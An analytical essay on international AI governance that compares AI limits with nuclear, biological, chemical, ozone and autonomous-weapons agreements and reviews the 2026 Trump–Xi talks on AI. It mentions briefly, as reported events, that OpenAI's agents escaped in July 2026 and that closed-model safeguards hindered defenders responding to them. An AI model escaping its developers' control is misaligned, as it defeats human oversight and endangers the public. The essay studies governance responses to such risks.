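Each side had asked the other to take the first irreversible step. The Soviet Union could not make its resources secret again once foreigners had surveyed them, and the United States could not easily rebuild its arsenal once it had destroyed it. An AI agreement would meet the same difficulty if the United States wanted a full list of China's chips before accepting any limits itself. But acting at the same time would be easier now. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to trade in 1946, while China and the United States both already have advanced AI and could exchange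 lists of data centres on the same day.

In other ways AI is harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. People had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the risk of losing control of AI is difficult to picture. Private companies, not governments, are developing most of the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. Nobody has identified a similar point at which a country would have enough AI.

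### How nuclear inspections grew

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament.

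*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty required little of either superpower, and a similar treaty on AI would mostly restrain countries that are not at the frontier, leaving the United States and China free to race.

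For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the materials and sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been trying to build a nuclear bomb, partly inside a complex they regularly visited. The agency did better in North Korea the following year, when its samples showed that the country had produced undeclared plutonium. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. But governments can refuse to sign it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

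Even with better tools, the International Atomic Energy Agency has depended on others to find hidden programmes and punish violations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002. The agency then inspected, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in a 2015 deal. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, although the agency's reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran later began to break the limits. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

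In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Alliances and pressure from the superpowers are part of the reason, but inspections also helped by giving many governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb.

Military attacks can undermine inspections, as they have in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into those sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). It has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities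 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

This is a warning for plans that combine inspections of AI data centres with threats to sabotage or bomb them, because a list of sites for inspectors can also be used to choose targets. Both the draft superintelligence treaty and the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two.

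Several proposals would create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, although *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything so elaborate. AI chips resemble uranium in that few places produce them and inspectors can count them. But the agency's estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb stays at roughly 8 kilograms, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Nuclear plants are also separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector there learns little about a country's banks or military. A single data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an army, which gives even an honest government more reasons to keep inspectors out.

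### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves and raise any suspicions with one another.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, secretly built up a huge weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the outside world learned the programme's scale only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War.

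One of them, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had believed the United States was doing the same, though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. In an assurance game, a false belief like this is enough to make a country race, and the convention offered no good way to correct it. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet Union if its leaders simply wanted an advantage, but they would have made the programme harder to hide.

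The case also shows how much a closed state can keep secret. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 people knew about such a project and acted independently, each person's chance of revealing it would have to be only about 1 in 43,000 for the secret to have even odds of surviving. The 1 per cent chance in the earlier whistleblower example may therefore be far too high for an authoritarian country.

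The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. Its organisation, modelled on the IAEA, has 193 members, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. That record is much better than the biological convention's, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the other members could do little more than suspend some of its rights. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The draft superintelligence treaty includes a similar right, which may also go unused if governments fear harming diplomatic relations.

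Like AI, biology has many peaceful uses that are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, and companies in both fields have secrets to protect. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of concern about such secrets. For now, training a frontier model is easier to spot than growing a dangerous germ, which takes only a small laboratory.

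### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It has since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the chemicals that would replace them and came to support a phase-out. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how the protocol combined binding commitments and regular reporting with incentives and penalties. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer members got extra time to comply and money from richer ones to pay for the change.

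The trade restrictions became more powerful as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves $20 million a year by staying out, but loses $1 million in trade for every member. It will stay out if there are ten members and join if there are 30. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising unexpectedly. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists discovered the problem without entering a factory, but a secret AI training run releases nothing comparable into the air except heat.

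An AI agreement could borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, which could work because so few companies make advanced chips, and it could offer poorer countries money or computing power for joining. Finding a substitute is harder for AI than it was for CFCs. A refrigerator works just as well with a different gas, but a less capable AI is a poor substitute for anyone who wants the most capable one. Companies might accept a limit more readily if systems below it could do most of the work that customers pay for. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have more to lose than DuPont did, because CFCs were a small part of its business.

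### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest precedent that involves AI itself is the long negotiation over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as blinding lasers, began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

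No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have backed non-binding resolutions:

- In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.
- In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal talks in New York. Russia again voted against.
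- In December 2025 another resolution passed by 164 votes to 6. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it defined them so narrowly that a ban would cover few weapons that armies want. Under its definition, for example, a weapon had to be impossible to stop after launch.

In November 2026 the Geneva convention held a review conference that could have started treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal:

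1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called for negotiating an "instrument" that would include prohibitions but might not be binding.
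5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had gone.

Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. On 24 November, Guterres again called for urgent negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

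Governments that want a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s after talks under the same convention disappointed them. More than 160 countries joined the resulting treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Such a treaty can still do good, because each country that clears its mines protects its own people, but a limit on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would do very little to slow the race.

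This failure is limited evidence about superintelligence, because governments have a stronger shared interest in limiting superintelligence than autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are cheap and useful in war now, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could harm the country that built it. But the Geneva proposal would not have sent inspectors into data centres or slowed any company's research, and after 12 years the parties still could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

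### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a different approach with a series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Governments that agree with the final text endorse it, and the others cannot block it. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

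Avoiding the veto produced texts but lost the signatures of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the race. More specific wording may have discouraged some governments from signing, and the change of administration in Washington probably mattered too. Both governments still appear to accept at least one of the principles involved, since Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should be involved in military AI decisions.

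### Which conditions hold for AI

Successful agreements did not all work in the same way, but several conditions recur:

| Condition | Where it helped | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The main rivals both want the limit | Non-Proliferation Treaty, American-Russian nuclear treaties | Not so far for frontier AI |
| The parties can count or measure what they are limiting | Missiles, plutonium, CFCs | Partly: inspectors can count chips but not algorithms |
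| Inspectors learn little about other secrets | Civilian nuclear plants | Not yet: devices that could protect secrets are prototypes |
| Staying out is costly | Montreal Protocol | For countries that import chips, but much less for the United States or China |
| There is an acceptable substitute | Montreal Protocol | Partly: weaker systems can do much useful work |

Rivals can want the same limit for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the American-Soviet treaty of 1972 on missile defences served people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage. An AI agreement might similarly appeal to Americans who hope to preserve a lead, Chinese officials who fear falling further behind, and people in both countries who are afraid of losing control.

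A shock can also change what governments want. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests the next year. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has had a smaller effect so far, perhaps because it did not kill anyone.

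The slow pace of earlier agreements is the least encouraging part of the record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 22 years after the Baruch Plan, and the International Atomic Energy Agency took almost three more decades to strengthen its inspections. Even the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning. At the pace the UN's Scientific Panel estimates, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle will grow 11-fold to 64-fold in two years, so negotiators would have to write limits for systems that did not exist when talks began.

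## Whether the United States and China will agree on limits

No agreement can do much to slow the race at the frontier unless the United States and China take part. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit how capable AI may become. American officials have also announced more in interviews than either government has put in writing:

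| Meeting | In writing | In interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A Chinese announcement of talks on AI | A protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November | Notification of incidents that affect national security |
| Shenzhen, November | No known text | Human involvement in military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" |

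### The talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. The White House wrote that the talks would address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety. The Chinese statement was vaguer and only listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

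In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House statement, quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance to come out of the talks. The promise was easy to make, since neither government is likely to want software to start a nuclear war, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word. It also covers only the decision itself, so a person could still order a launch because an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles.

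The two governments never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks after Trump took office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, a phrase that Chinese officials also use. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

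China announced the AI talks four days after Trump left. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

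The two sides described the purpose differently. Guo spoke of developing AI and governing it for the common good. Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices so that "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals, "don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University quotes him as also saying that the United States would put its own values into the practices and "roll those out to the world". Trump said only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

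Bessent's protocol would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download, including criminals. Taken literally, it would stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models with open weights. Brookings lists the treatment of open models among the issues the dialogue has to settle. Open models can also help defenders. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to use those models against OpenAI's escaped agents. They used an open Chinese model instead.

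### Washington in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. This was the first official dialogue on AI since Trump's return to office. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue.

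On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump seemed to dismiss new rules. He posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

Xi, by contrast, told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). But the ministry's account includes no proposal for a particular rule. Trump may therefore have been wrong about China's attitude to guardrails in general but right that Xi was not asking for a specific limit.

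After the summit, both governments announced in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a further dialogue on AI in November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

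The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Washington summit said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry used "AI" throughout its account of the leaders' talks. The new name could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for the whole technology. A future promise to control superintelligence might therefore apply to all AI, including today's chatbots, or only to systems that do not exist yet.

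### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Under the OECD's definitions, an escape that a company stopped in time would be a hazard, not an incident, but the two governments would presumably want to hear about some hazards too. They also need to decide whether reporting is mandatory. Bessent proposed notification, which suggests that each side would have to tell the other. The wording agreed in September, a "communication mechanism", could mean just a telephone number.

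The channel would be most useful when an accident looked like an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They also believe that Washington would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, and would falsely claim an accident 40 per cent of the time if it had ordered an attack. If Washington reports an accident, the officials' estimate of the chance that it was one should rise from 50 to 69 per cent, and if Washington stays silent, it should fall to 14 per cent.

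Silence would therefore look more suspicious than it does now. That could be dangerous if the American government did not know about the escape, which is quite possible because private companies run most frontier systems. The channel would work better if companies had to report escapes quickly to their own government. Evidence that outsiders could examine would also help by making a false claim harder to sustain.

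Even a very good communication channel between the United States and China would only reduce the danger of a misunderstanding after something has gone wrong. Each country would remain free to build whatever it likes, and would be no less likely to race.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as first saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

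These are different rules. A general could approve a large drone attack and leave software to choose every target, which would satisfy the rule about starting major operations but break the one about any military decision. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

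Checking compliance would be difficult even with a clear definition. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval in peacetime and attack without it after a software update. Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. That seems optimistic, because an army that waited for human approval might lose a war to one that didn't. Each side would therefore have the strongest reason to abandon the rule during a war, when the rule would matter most.

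The evidence for a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated news report, says that the leaders agreed to establish them. Trump claimed less in the NBC interview it quotes: "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". He was describing an opinion that he believed Xi shared rather than a rule. The safeguards that Bessent described the next day concerned military use.

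In their public remarks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Trump, who had rejected new guardrails in September, was willing to praise minimal ones in November. This may be a small change in policy or only in wording.

### What to expect in Miami

The two leaders are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their main unfinished business is trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", according to AsiaOne.

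The leaders could still make some progress on AI without agreeing to anything new. If they published the Shenzhen understanding in both languages, outsiders could see whether both governments think they agreed to the same thing. They could also define an AI incident and name the officials who would answer a call about one. A limit on frontier development would be very surprising, since neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

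### Why they still compete

The American government tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. Xi had made looser controls one of his main requests in September, according to Roytburg. In May Fudan University had called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two sides were sincere about AI talks. The United States did badly on that test in November, though American officials would reply that they never offered chips in exchange for safety.

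The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips shows how little each side trusts the other. By the time of the Beijing summit, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. The total, roughly 750,000 chips at most, would be enough for about 25 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. An agreement with inspections would raise the same fears, because China would have to trust monitoring equipment that Americans had helped to design or examine.

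Accusations of copying add to the mistrust. Before the Beijing summit, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that intellectual property would be near the top of the September agenda, along with the risks of frontier AI. Protecting intellectual property conflicts with cooperating on safety. Experts can compare safety methods more easily if they share details of how their models work, but American officials have less reason to share them if they expect Chinese companies to use them to catch up.

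Both sides also think they are negotiating from strength. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Fudan University cites a Stanford University report that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. If each government expects its bargaining position to improve, neither has much reason to make concessions now.

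Military rivalry makes restraint harder still. At the Washington summit, Xi also pressed Trump to oppose independence for Taiwan. A war over the island would threaten the supply of advanced chips, and both armed forces would want the best AI available to fight it. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

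### What both sides fear

Experts in the two countries warn of much the same dangers. Before the Beijing summit, analysts expected Trump and Xi to share concerns about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI, according to Malay Mail (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, and that small groups could gain biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories.

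A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She wants the governments to focus on narrow problems where they clearly share a risk. Her suggestions include comparing safety testing methods, agreeing on terminology and rehearsing responses to AI accidents, either together or in parallel. These steps seem achievable because neither country would have to reveal its best models or slow down.

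Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call "track II" talks, have covered some of this ground for years. The participants are usually academics and former officials, who can explore ideas without committing their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), by Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of one such dialogue on AI and national security, and it also identifies cyber and biological risks as shared concerns. Those seven years include the period when official talks had stopped, so some people on each side still knew whom to call when their governments were ready to start again. The Chinese and Western researchers who published a paper on verification in November are working on the harder problem of how either country could check a limit on frontier AI.

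Most of these shared fears concern terrorists, criminals or accidents. Such fears give the two governments good reasons to protect models from theft and to warn each other of trouble, but not necessarily to stop building better models. Fear of losing control of AI would be a stronger reason to stop. The analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that losing control would hurt both countries, but disagreed about how likely it was.

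### Whether two countries are enough

If Washington and Beijing can settle these matters between themselves, the UN and the OECD may have little to do. The two governments set up the incident channel without either organisation. Earlier treaties also seem to have worked better when fewer countries negotiated them. In two-way talks, the governments can trade concessions on chips, tariffs and AI rules, while a UN conference would have to satisfy many governments that have no frontier AI to limit.

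The American government seems to prefer it this way. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say the government had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw the event mainly as a backdrop for Trump's meeting with Xi. Yet the G20 is one of the few economic forums that include both the United States and China, and its members endorsed common AI principles in 2019. Bessent's plan to spread American practices around the world leaves other governments little to do except adopt them.

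A serious limit would need more countries than the United States and China. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If American and Chinese laboratories stopped at some threshold, a company elsewhere might eventually pass it. Other countries would have to apply the same limit, and they would probably want something in return.

At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. Many developing countries would have the same worry about a limit written by the United States and China. The UN is the obvious place to negotiate this, perhaps by offering access to computing power in exchange for compliance. But a wider negotiation would be slower, and the United States might refuse to offer that access.

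A wider body could also assess evidence neutrally. If China reported that one of its models had escaped by accident, American officials might not believe it, and Chinese officials would be just as likely to doubt a similar American report. The UN's Scientific Panel could examine the evidence, as it did after the Hugging Face breach. The panel took two months on that case, which would be far too slow in a crisis but fast enough to settle an argument afterwards. The OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards could save the negotiators some work, although Chinese officials might prefer not to adopt them because China is not an OECD member.

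Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a way to combine the two approaches when he addressed the Security Council. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global system of alerts. The United States and China could develop and test the verification systems between themselves before other countries joined. Starting with these two makes sense because most countries have no frontier laboratories to inspect, but the plan depends on both governments moving on to the harder steps after the easy ones.

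Bilateral arrangements can also disappear when leaders change. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden, and much of the progress in 2026 has depended on Trump's warm relationship with Xi. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thinks the working-level and military contacts agreed in September are an attempt to make the new stability last, according to ABC News. The UN's Global Dialogue will continue whoever governs in Washington or Beijing, but a future president could ignore it, just as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal.
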